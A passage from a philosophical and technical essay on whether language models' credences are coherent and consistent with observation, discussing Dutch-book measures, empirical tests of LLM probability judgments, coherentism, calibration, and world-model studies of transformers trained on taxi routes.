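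This is compatible with the claim in *Revealed Rationality* that a computer can find the best Dutch book efficiently, because "efficiently" there means that the time grows moderately with the number of possible outcomes. The number of outcomes can itself grow enormously with the number of claims. If a stock's daily return falls into one of four ranges, there are 4 possible outcomes for one day and 256 for four days. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no claims have more than a million possible outcomes.

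Taken literally, the two-part definition excludes every finite system with a reasonably rich set of beliefs. It could still describe an ideal, but it is not much use for comparing models, because most of the models anyone wants to compare are imperfect and would fail it equally.

One remedy is to measure incoherence by degree. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that imperfect thinkers benefit from getting closer to coherence even if they never reach it. The accuracy argument supports her. If the weather model moved only halfway to 0.31 and 0.69, its error when it rains would fall from 0.9572 to about 0.9535, and its error when it stays dry would also fall. However, not every move to less incoherent credences is guaranteed to reduce the error in both cases.

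Dutch books provide a natural measure of degree. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, take the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee when the stakes add up to one dollar:

L(p) = max over bets b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the model's credence in claim i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the claim is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The bettor chooses the stakes that give the largest guaranteed profit. For the credences 0.36 and 0.74, staking half a dollar against each claim guarantees $0.05, which is the most possible. These credences can also be made coherent by changing each by at most 0.05, and no smaller limit would work. This limit always equals the guaranteed profit, so L can also be treated as a distance, without reference to betting.

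If two groups of claims have no logical connection, the measure's score for both together is the higher of their two scores. Oddly, a model with a hundred unrelated faults of 0.05 therefore scores the same as a model with one such fault. Other measures add up the faults, and it is not obvious which measure is best.

Another way to make the requirement achievable is to check only a few claims at a time. Dragonevskiy considers bettors who can combine at most k claims, which keeps the check fast for any fixed k but misses some incoherence. Suppose exactly one of three labels is correct and a model has a credence of 0.4 in each. Any two of these credences are compatible with the axioms, since they add up to only 0.8, but all three add up to 1.2 instead of 1. A bettor would therefore have to combine all three claims to find the incoherence.

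*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them daily as it finds more proofs. These probabilities can't be coherent from the start, because that would require knowing every logical consequence of the algorithm's axioms. But the paper proves that no strategy a computer can run reasonably quickly will make unlimited profits by betting against them while risking only a limited amount. For example, before calculating a very distant digit of pi, the algorithm can learn to give each possible value a probability of about 0.1.

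This lets a reasoner be uncertain about mathematics and still count as consistent, which the ordinary axioms don't allow. But the guarantee only holds in the long run, so large mistakes are possible on any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantee also applies to a whole sequence of credences, whereas the axioms only restrict credences held at a single time and don't specify how to change them.

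Measuring incoherence on a stated set of claims seems more useful for judging an actual model. Rationality under the two-part definition then becomes a matter of degree, and a model that counts as rational on a small set of claims may look worse on a larger one, because adding claims can raise L but never lower it.

### Whether incoherence is a fault in itself

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), the philosopher Niko Kolodny doubted that we have any reason to be coherent as such. In his view, we have reason to believe what the evidence supports. When beliefs conflict, at least one of them usually lacks that support, and the lack of support is the real fault. The weather model with credences of 0.36 and 0.74 seems to fit this account well. The record supports a credence of 0.64 in no rain, so 0.74 is wrong, and correcting it removes the incoherence without a separate rule that credences must add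 up to 1.

But evidence isn't always so precise. Suppose a patchy record supports only a credence between 0.30 and 0.40 in rain, and so between 0.60 and 0.70 in no rain. A model with credences of 0.40 and 0.70 stays within both ranges but is still incoherent. Kolodny could answer that the evidence permits only certain pairs of credences, not each credence separately. That would work, but it makes coherence part of what it means for evidence to permit something, so the explanation of the model's fault would then depend on coherence. Kolodny's position is much stronger if the evidence always supports exactly one credence.

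Even if Kolodny is right, a coherence check can reveal faults in forecasts before the outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar asked a language model about stock returns on single days two, five and ten years after the date of the forecast. Nobody can score those forecasts for accuracy yet, but their average incoherence was between 0.0070 and 0.0080.

In "How Bad Is Incoherence?" (2016), the psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig looked for evidence that people who violate rules of coherence lose money, health or happiness as a result, and reported finding very little. People seldom meet a bookmaker who knows all their credences, and they can stop betting when they start to lose.

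This is a strong objection to the claim that incoherence ruins people, but the two-part definition doesn't need that claim. The definition is about epistemic rationality, and according to the accuracy argument, incoherent credences lose some accuracy in every case. The loss may be small, though; for the weather model it was only 0.005. Incoherence may also cause more trouble for software than for people, because software often acts on a model's probabilities automatically. If a program accepts any claim with a probability above 0.5, an incoherent model can lead it to accept both a claim and its negation, or to reject both, depending on how a programmer worded the question.

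### Tests on language models

In 2025, Lin and colleagues tested 12 language models on simple ordering tasks. They gave the models sets of 20 items with dates, 20 US cities and 51 US states (counting one extra region), and asked about every pair of items in a set, such as which came earlier or which was further east. They drew an arrow between the two items for each answer. If a model's answers are consistent, the items can be arranged so that every arrow points forward. A loop from A to B to C and back to A is a contradiction. The inconsistency score is based on the number of backward arrows in the arrangement that has the fewest. Finding that arrangement is NP-complete, so they used a fast approximation that can overstate the score.

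DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, scored between 1.05% and 9.50% on the dated items and 0% on the east-west order of the cities. Smaller models were far less consistent, with scores of up to 89.7%. But size didn't guarantee consistency, since Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 79.5% on the east-west order of the states. Many models made mistakes with negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. A model that always reversed their order would have produced a consistent mirror image of the map, so the high scores suggest that the models reversed it only some of the time.

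Newer models have replaced all of these, and part of the study measured errors rather than inconsistency. When the researchers gave the models enough information to work out every relation in a family tree, the score was the percentage of wrong answers, and the best model scored 1.96%. A wrong answer doesn't have to contradict the model's other output, but some did. DeepSeek-R1, for example, identified the same person as one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

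Lin and colleagues also treat consistency as only half of what a model needs. Their other requirement is "reality-alignment", which resembles fit with observation.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested credences against the probability axioms, whereas ordering tasks test beliefs. The study mainly examined Jev, a model released by the company TypeSafe in September 2026 that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. The researchers used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. In 100 of the items, for example, the task was to judge whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They asked three questions about each label (whether it was correct, whether it was not correct, and whether one of the other two was correct) and one question about which of the three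 was correct. The axioms fix how these ten answers should relate, so the researchers could test consistency without knowing the correct label.

The table gives the average size of the violations. The figures for Qwen use the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" (or to the option letters) as the first token of its answer.

| What should hold | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| A label and its negation add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
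| A label and "one of the other two" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| The three labels add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| A label has the same probability in both question formats | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Jev came much closer to coherence, but its violations were too large to be random variation. Repeating identical questions suggested that a coherent model with the same noise would have scored only 0.013 on the negation test. Jev tended to give every label too much probability, averaging 0.38 where the axioms require an average of one third. Its three probabilities added to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

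Qwen erred in the opposite direction, answering "no" both to a label and to its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. On the items about whether a hypothesis followed, its average credence was 0.11 that it did and 0.42 that it didn't, which add up to only 0.53. But when the researchers asked Qwen to write its probabilities down, the average violation of the negation rule fell to 0.122, and the two numbers tended to add up to slightly more than 1 instead of less. At least some of the incoherence therefore comes from the method of extracting credences. This is a problem for formulas like the Minimal Assent Connection, which also relies on the probability of assenting and dissenting replies.

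A model can follow one rule of probability closely and still break another. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 for 78 probabilities about the 2020 US presidential election, such as the chance that Biden would win both Ohio and Missouri. They repeated this 553 times, each time giving the model the age, gender, education and home state of a person who had answered the same questions before the election. The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for the human participants. But 18.8% of its judgments about two events together rated both happening as more probable than one of them alone, compared with 58.5% for the humans. GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers, which may have made it easier to keep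 some of them consistent.

These tests check selected rules, but Andrews argues for checking all of them at once. By de Finetti's theorem, a model whose answers allow no Dutch book has passed every possible test of coherence on those answers. *Revealed Rationality* contains no experiment, but Andrews and Sarkar ran this check on 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. There were four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events. They asked each question in a separate conversation so the models couldn't see their other answers.

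All 15 models were incoherent on average. The guaranteed profit to a bettor per dollar of stakes ranged from about $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although this alone doesn't show that coherence is a sign of truth. In one of its worse sets of answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. A bettor could stake a third of a dollar on each of the small movements and a third against the combination, for a certain profit of about $0.011.

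Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Incoherence rose the most in some of the cases where the person asking said they felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even mentioning that their phone battery was at 70% had an effect. Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were the same in all five repetitions. But the incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one question, so the model can evidently give coherent answers when it considers them together. Whether its separate answers form one inconsistent set of beliefs depends on whether the same believer holds them all.

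Andrews proposes assigning the model a role, such as weather forecaster, and testing only the answers it gives in that role. If those answers change when a question is reworded, they count as incoherent. However, Dragonevskiy shows that a model could fail this test because it learned its training text well. For example, a text might be by two equally prolific writers, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. If the phrasing of a question makes it 60% likely that the first writer is answering, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6. If the phrasing instead makes it 60% likely that the second writer is answering, the model will give 0.4. Someone could then buy a bet on the claim at 0.4, sell it at 0.6 and be sure of a profit of 0.2.

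Both numbers are right as predictions about the text, because style is evidence of who is writing, but they are wrong as credences in the claim, because a user's phrasing has no bearing on whether the claim is true. More text of the same kind would only make the model better at predicting the two writers.

A model could pass all of these checks and still have bad values or inaccurate beliefs. Andrews emphasizes that coherence is neutral about values, and the same is true of the checks on choices in his paper. A model may act on consistent probabilities and consistent preferences when, in his words, "both could be terrible". This is harmless for a definition of epistemic rationality, which isn't supposed to judge a model's preferences. Coherence is also neutral about facts, which matters more. Li, He and Li note that a system could pass all their tests by giving one third to every label and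 two thirds to every negation, without ever reading the question.

### Repairing incoherent credences

Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, proposes correcting a model's credences after it has produced them. Suppose a vision system assigns an object P(cup) = 0.9 and P(container) = 0.6. Every cup is a container, so the credence in "container" should be at least as high as the credence in "cup". The proposed method, projection, replaces the credences with the nearest coherent ones. If we measure distance by squared differences, the result is 0.75 for both.

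As the accuracy argument guarantees, this reduces the total squared error in every case: from 0.17 to 0.125 if the object is a cup, from 0.97 to 0.625 if it is some other container, and from 1.17 to 1.125 if it isn't a container at all. But projection adjusts both credences equally, even if one is more reliable. If the system is very good at recognizing cups and has seldom seen the label "container", it would be better to leave the credence in "cup" at 0.9 and raise the credence in "container" to match. Both repairs are coherent, so choosing between them requires information about how reliable the system is.

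Training can also make a model more coherent. In 2023, Betz and Richardson trained language models on artificial text and found that further training on the models' own output made their credences more coherent. More recently, Dragonevskiy trained small models, of up to 7 billion parameters, by penalizing them whenever a bettor could construct a Dutch book against their answers. This reduced the profit a bettor could make from bets on a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100. However, half of the training runs produced models whose answers were coherent but uninformative. Also rewarding calibration, which requires probabilities to match how often the claims are true, prevented this without making the models less accurate at their tasks.

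## What consistency with observation requires

Someone who believed every sentence of a carefully plotted novel, and nothing else, would have consistent beliefs, but most of them would be false, and comparing them with one another would never reveal this. The swapped weather model has a milder form of the same fault. The definition's second requirement is meant to exclude models with this fault, but "consistent with observation" can mean at least four things, and some of those meanings exclude far too few models.

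### Coherent beliefs with no contact with the world

This problem arises in coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by how well it coheres with a person's other beliefs. Coherence here usually requires beliefs to support one another, not just to avoid contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three beliefs about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum of money the next day. These beliefs would support one another even if someone had made up all three.

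The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to each other, so it gives no reason to think they are true of anything outside the system. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system, there could be others that are equally coherent and contradict it. If coherence were enough for justification, people would be justified in believing any of these systems. Most influential coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs that are close to experience.

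In his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, the philosopher Laurence BonJour gave that role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to a person without inference. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* quotes his example of a red book on a desk. The belief that comes to mind includes the book's approximate size and shape and a fairly specific shade of red, but the person doesn't work any of this out. Something outside the person's system of beliefs causes the belief, but its justification comes from inside the system. The person also believes that spontaneous beliefs of this kind are usually true, which is a reason to accept this one. BonJour's Observation Requirement is that any justified system of beliefs about the world must contain spontaneous beliefs that are likely to be true according to the system itself.

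Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, points out that this is ambiguous. It could mean only that people must believe that some of their beliefs come from experience, which is compatible with coherentism but guarantees no contact with the world. Or it could mean that some of the beliefs must really come from experience. This guarantees contact, but justification no longer depends only on relations among beliefs, so the theory is no longer coherentist.

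An invented record can easily satisfy the weaker version. Suppose the swapped weather model also contains a made-up log, in which rain followed 4 of the 40 falls and came on 45 of the other 60 days, and the belief that this log is reliable. Its credences of 0.10 and 0.75 match the log perfectly, so judged by the model's own beliefs they were learned from observation, even though nobody observed those days.

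BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, accepted the objection. He had replied in his book that people must actually hold and apply the system, and that an invented one wouldn't stay coherent in use. He came to see that this reply relies on people's direct awareness of which beliefs occur to them, whereas a coherentist can appeal only to further beliefs. He wrote that coherentism could offer a "semblance of empirical input" but couldn't guarantee actual empirical input.

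So the Observation Requirement fails as a defense of coherentism. The two-part definition can adopt the stronger version because it isn't a coherentist theory. It compares the model's beliefs with the actual record, whatever the model believes the record to be. But it still has to explain how an experience, which isn't a sentence, can support a claim about the world, and BonJour doubts that Haack has explained this. She describes an experience by the situation that would normally produce it, such as looking at a rabbit three feet away in good light, and he objects that she merely stipulates this description. A model that learns from written records avoids the difficulty because someone has already put the observations into words or numbers, but it then depends on whoever did so.

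### Compatibility, adequacy, likelihood and support

The weakest interpretation of "consistent with observation" is logical compatibility, meaning the model's beliefs and the observations could all be true. This test can reject flat assertions, such as the belief that it never rains without a fall in the barometer, which six days in the record refute. But a credence strictly between 0 and 1 is logically compatible with either outcome. Given the barometer readings, the swapped model assigns a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴ to the actual sequence of wet and dry days. Because that isn't zero, the model passes, and so does nearly every other probabilistic model.

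Empirical adequacy is a much stronger standard than logical compatibility. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. He was describing the aim of science, and he argued that people can accept a theory of electrons without believing in electrons, provided the theory is right about what they can observe. But empirical adequacy covers every observable event, including future ones and ones that nobody witnesses, which is too much to ask of a rational believer. The drinker whose barman served him petrol fails this standard without being irrational. Restricting the standard to events that someone has observed would solve this problem, but for a model with credences it would leave only logical compatibility.

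Likelihood replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observations. Statisticians usually take the logarithm, so that the days add up instead of multiplying:

ln L = Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to what happened on day i. The model that matches the record gave 0.75 to rain on 30 days, 0.25 to dry weather on 10, 0.10 to rain on 6 and 0.90 to dry weather on 54:

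30 ln 0.75 + 10 ln 0.25 + 6 ln 0.10 + 54 ln 0.90 ≈ −42.0

The same calculation for the swapped model gives −146.7. Values closer to zero are better, and the difference of 104.7 means the record is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ times more probable under the matching model than under the swapped one.

A low likelihood is little evidence against a model by itself, since even the matching model gives this exact sequence a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the swapped model's credences were right, its log-likelihood over these 100 days would average −46.7, with a standard deviation of about 5.6. Its actual log-likelihood is 18 standard deviations below that average. The record is therefore overwhelming evidence against the swapped model, even though it is logically compatible with the model.

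On the remaining interpretation, a model is consistent with observation if the evidence supports it. In "Evidentialism" (1985), the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argue that an attitude towards a claim is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Likelihood and support usually agree, but not always. Suppose the record covered a single day, on which the barometer fell and it rained. A credence of 1 in rain after a fall would then have the highest possible likelihood, but one day doesn't support certainty. Similarly, a model that had memorized the dates of the 36 wet days would have a log-likelihood of 0, the maximum, but the evidence wouldn't support its forecast for day 101 at all.

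The two-part definition should require support, because likelihood alone would count the memorizing model as ideal. Support is harder to measure, since Conee and Feldman give no formula for it and a Bayesian formula needs a prior. Likelihood is easy to calculate, and it is a much better guide to support on observations the model hasn't learned from, where memorized dates don't help. The definition still has only two parts if we adopt Conee and Feldman's view, because an attitude can fit the evidence in their sense even if the evidence didn't produce it. They call beliefs that are also based on the evidence "well-founded".

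### Why calibration is not enough

A model can be calibrated without being useful. It is calibrated if, among the events it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. It rained on 36 of the 100 days, so a model that gives rain a credence of 0.36 every day is perfectly calibrated, and its log-likelihood is exactly what we would expect if 0.36 were right. But it is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella, because its forecast is the same every day.

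The Brier score exposes the problem. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0, so lower is better. (It counts only the credence in rain, so it is half the squared error used in the accuracy argument, which also counted the credence in no rain.) The constant forecast scores

0.36 × (1 − 0.36)² + 0.64 × (0 − 0.36)² ≈ 0.230

while the matching model scores 0.129.

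| Model | Calibrated on the record | Log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the record | yes | −42.0 | 0.129 |
| Always 0.36 | yes | −65.3 | 0.230 |
| Swapped | no | −146.7 | 0.552 |
| Memorized dates | yes | 0 | 0 |

For forecasts that take only a few values, we can split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

The calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often it rained on the days with that forecast. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of rain, b, which is 0.36. It measures how well the forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones. The last term is 0.230 for every model. The constant forecast has zero calibration error and zero resolution. The matching model has a resolution of 0.101, which brings its score down to 0.129. The swapped model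 is the matching model with its two forecasts reversed. It has the same resolution, because it separates the same two groups of days, but it also has a calibration error of 0.423.

The constant forecast can be rational. Someone who knew only how many days were wet, and nothing about barometers, would have no evidence for anything better than 0.36. A model that has learned from the whole record and still forecasts 0.36 every day has such evidence but doesn't use it, and calibration can't distinguish the two cases.

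### Errors in the record and the theories behind it

A model should not have to agree exactly with every observation, because observers make errors. Suppose it rains on 10% of the days without a fall, and the observer writes down the wrong weather one day in 20. Then, among the days without a fall, the observer correctly records rain on 9.5% (0.10 × 0.95) and wrongly records it on 4.5% (0.90 × 0.05), so about a third of these recorded wet days were really dry. A model should treat each entry as evidence of the weather, because agreeing with every entry would mean copying all of these errors.

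Even a careful observation depends on theory. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the physicist Pierre Duhem imagined a visitor to a laboratory who sees an iron bar swing and a mirror throw a band of light onto a scale. The experimenter explains that he is measuring the electrical resistance of some coils, which nobody could see without knowing a good deal of physics. Duhem concluded that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or one of the theories used alongside it is false, but the experiment doesn't establish which. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to all our beliefs about the world, and argued that we can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others.

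The swapped weather model can escape in this way. Suppose its defender claims that the observer mixed up the two columns and wrote "fall" whenever the barometer had not fallen. The 40 recorded falls become days without a fall, for which the model's credence in rain is 0.75, and the other 60 days become falls, for which it is 0.10. The log-likelihood rises from −146.7 to −42.0, the same as for the matching model. (The defender also has to raise the credence in a fall from 0.40 to 0.60.)

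The record can still test the model. The claim about the observer is also a claim about the world, and we could soon settle it with a second barometer. Reading a barometer requires a theory about air pressure and mercury, not a theory about rain, so using the readings to test a rain forecast isn't circular. But we have to judge the model together with its claims about how the record was made. Internal consistency helps, because a claim about the observer used to explain away the record has to be consistent with all the model's other claims about observers.

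What people can learn by looking also depends on their other beliefs and abilities. Haack argues that nobody could believe there is a dog in the room without other beliefs about dogs and about recognizing a familiar animal at three yards. In her example of a day-old chick, normal observers can't tell its sex by looking, so even a close view in good light gives them little reason to believe that it is female.

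### What a model can observe in text

During pre-training, a language model can't measure the weather. It observes only text in which people make claims. If an article states that it rained on Tuesday, the model's observation could be that it rained or that someone wrote that it did. If every claim counts as an observed fact, no consistent model can fit the observations, because some claims contradict others. If only the writing counts, a model can fit the observations perfectly by predicting what people write, without also predicting whether it rained, as in the earlier case of the two writers who disagree.

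In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide what counts as evidence for a system meant to answer questions honestly without pursuing goals of its own. A preprocessing step labels every record before training. Direct measurements, the output of computations and proven statements count as factual observations. Almost everything else is a "communication act", a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the system would store the fact that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, rather than the claim itself.

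The truth of a claim becomes a hidden variable that the system has to infer. When a record has the form "source S asserted X", training forces the system to include X itself in the possible explanation for that record. The aim is to approximate the probability of X given a prior and all the records.

Suppose that the *Herald* reports rain on Tuesday and the *Courier* reports dry weather. Both records are true, so the observations don't contradict each other. Let the credence in rain before reading either paper be 0.36. The *Herald* reports rain on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. The *Courier* is less reliable, and reports dry weather on 60% of dry days but also on 40% of wet ones. If the papers make their mistakes independently, the odds of rain are

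(0.36 / 0.64) × (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.40 / 0.60) = 3.375

This is a credence of about 0.77. The independence matters because ten papers that copied the same agency report would count as roughly one source.

Bengio and colleagues make two assumptions that they think need empirical testing. First, they assume that, given enough data, facts about the world will be central to the best explanations of what people say. They argue that states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, and that a single fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many sources say in many contexts. Second, they assume that the system will interpret a plain statement of X as intended, even in subjects where its data mostly presents such statements as things people said. Researchers could test this by rewording or translating a claim and checking whether its probability changes.

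The assumption about facts is plausible for the weather but more doubtful for popular errors. If thousands of sources repeat a myth, "most people believe X" explains the repetition at least as well as X does. Only measurements or other independent evidence can distinguish between the two explanations, and some subjects have little such evidence. In those cases, the system should remain uncertain. Bengio and colleagues recommend uncertainty or abstention when the data don't determine what a claim means.

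They also define a condition called epistemic caution, because a system can be calibrated on average and still be confident of a few falsehoods. With a tolerance of 0.1, the system fails on a question if its credence is above 0.95 when the ideal Bayesian probability is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the ideal is above 0.10. They prove that such failures become arbitrarily rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the system's credences converge to the ideal ones on almost all questions.

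The proposal is still theoretical. The paper contains no experiments and gives requirements for the preprocessing but no algorithm, and its claims about accuracy hold only with unlimited data and computation. The factual labels are another weak point. Since the system treats factual records as true, it would be certain of any false statement labelled as fact. One of the paper's examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which has to be inferred from observations. Bengio and colleagues expect labelling mistakes to be rare and suggest data-quality checks. It would be safer to treat instruments like other sources, by recording that the thermometer read 20 degrees and letting the system infer the temperature.

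Even so, recording that someone made a claim seems to be the right way to apply the two-part definition to text. The two requirements then no longer directly conflict, because a consistent model can accept that people said contradictory things. A model also can't meet the definition merely by imitating those people, as long as the definition applies to its beliefs about whether the claims are true and not just to its predictions of text.

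### The taxi map

A model can fit its observations very well on one kind of prediction and badly on another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a sequence listing the start, the destination and every turn between them. The routes were either shortest paths, shortest paths with random variation to represent traffic, or random walks. The city map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

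On the usual test, nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal. The model trained on shortest paths also found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But predicting a legal next step can be easy. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players can drop a disk into any of seven columns that isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with perfect next-step predictions has recovered all the rules of its world, but a model with almost perfect predictions may have recovered very little.

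They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible from both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50 on this test, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. The researchers also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, which included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They also tested detours. When the shortest-path model had a 10% chance at each step of having to take the legal turn it ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%.

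The same pattern appeared in logic puzzles about seating arrangements. GPT-4, now several generations old, solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it allowed the same further statements after different clues that left the same arrangements possible. In 2025, Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* cited the taxi result to support the view that today's generative AI learns "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb that may contradict each other.

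In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activations and reached a different conclusion, that the model had an accurate map and used it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, at least 90% of the time, when the taxi was there. The model also represented exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. When they edited the taxi's position inside the network, the next move suited the new position in 93% of 200 test cases, and in none without the edit.

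The model's main problem was keeping track of the taxi's location. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long ride, when the taxi is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the patterns for other intersections can interfere with it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at this one. Positions this late and this far from the destination made up 0.1% of positions in familiar rides, but 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map.

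Beckmann and colleagues also looked at 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model had the correct position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test of onward routes. The errors came later, during difficult continuations. Strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout a ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. But it raised the score for onward routes only from 0.52 to 0.69, so poor tracking may not be the whole explanation.

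This correction doesn't apply to the models trained on shortest paths. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on exact shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on varied ones. Those two models do seem to lack a good map, although nearly all of their predicted turns were legal too. Models with similar scores on the next turn therefore differed greatly in what they had learned.

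Beckmann and colleagues cite two later studies that found related problems. In a 2026 study by Lepori and others, language models learned a representation from their context but sometimes failed to use it. In a 2025 study, Vafa and others found that models tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. The random-walk taxi model does this too, but the grouping does less harm there, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still choose a legal turn.

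The random-walk model is still inconsistent with observation, though less so than its reconstructed map suggested. The starting point and the turns so far determine exactly where the taxi is, so a model that puts it elsewhere has a belief that contradicts its evidence, even if its map is good. This fault would barely affect a likelihood or Brier score averaged over ordinary rides, because the positions that cause it are so rare in those rides.

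## Whether consistent beliefs are more likely to be true

In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but he argued that their agreement can make the story highly probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several told the same one. Lewis thought the same was true of memories and the senses. If he was right, agreement among a model's beliefs is a sign that they are true, and internal consistency, the definition's first requirement, helps a model describe the world accurately.

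Suppose a claim starts with even odds and each witness is 1.5 times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 1.5. Two reports raise the odds to 2.25, a credence of 0.69, and ten raise them to about 58, a credence of 0.98. But if nine of the ten witnesses copied the tenth, there is only one independent report, and the credence is 0.60.

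Even a slight suspicion of copying makes agreement among witnesses much weaker evidence for a claim. Suppose each witness, when independent, has a 0.6 probability of reporting the claim if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. If there is a 1% chance that all ten copied a single source, their agreement raises the credence to only 0.74 instead of 0.98. Unanimity is evidence of copying as well as of truth, because ten independent witnesses of this quality would all report a true claim only about six times in a thousand, while witnesses who copy always agree.

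Lewis's witnesses also support each other's accounts, which is more than consistency requires. A model could hold any of more than a million combinations of beliefs about 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions. All of them are consistent, but only one is entirely true. Mutual support, which is what coherentists mean by coherence, might make beliefs more probable.

### Witnesses with no credibility

BonJour agreed with Lewis that agreement among witnesses is powerful evidence, but claimed in his 1985 book that the witnesses need no credibility of their own as long as they are independent. The philosopher Michael Huemer gave a proof against this in 1997. A witness with no credibility is just as likely to report a claim if it is false as if it is true, so each report multiplies the odds of the claim by 1, and even ten such reports leave the odds unchanged.

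BonJour's defenders have questioned the proof's definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes William Roche's suggestion that BonJour meant a witness without credibility to be one whose report leaves the claim's probability at 0.5. But if the probability started at 0.1, a report that raises it to 0.5 must be nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the witness is already fairly credible. A second report like it would raise the probability to 0.9. Huemer later rejected his proof because he no longer accepted its definitions of independence and credibility. He showed that under his new definitions agreement can raise the probability of a claim, but not that it must.

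On the usual definitions, then, agreement among beliefs can strengthen a connection that each belief already has with the truth, but it can't create one. This is a numerical form of the isolation objection. A model's connection with the truth has to come from observation, so internal consistency helps little if the model has no contact with the world.

### Stories that improve with detail

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that greater mutual support can make beliefs less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with an animal called Tweety. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims support one another much better than the original two, but they are less likely to all be true, because not every flightless bird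 is a penguin. The Linda example depends on the same rule, that adding a claim to a set can't make the whole set more likely to be true.

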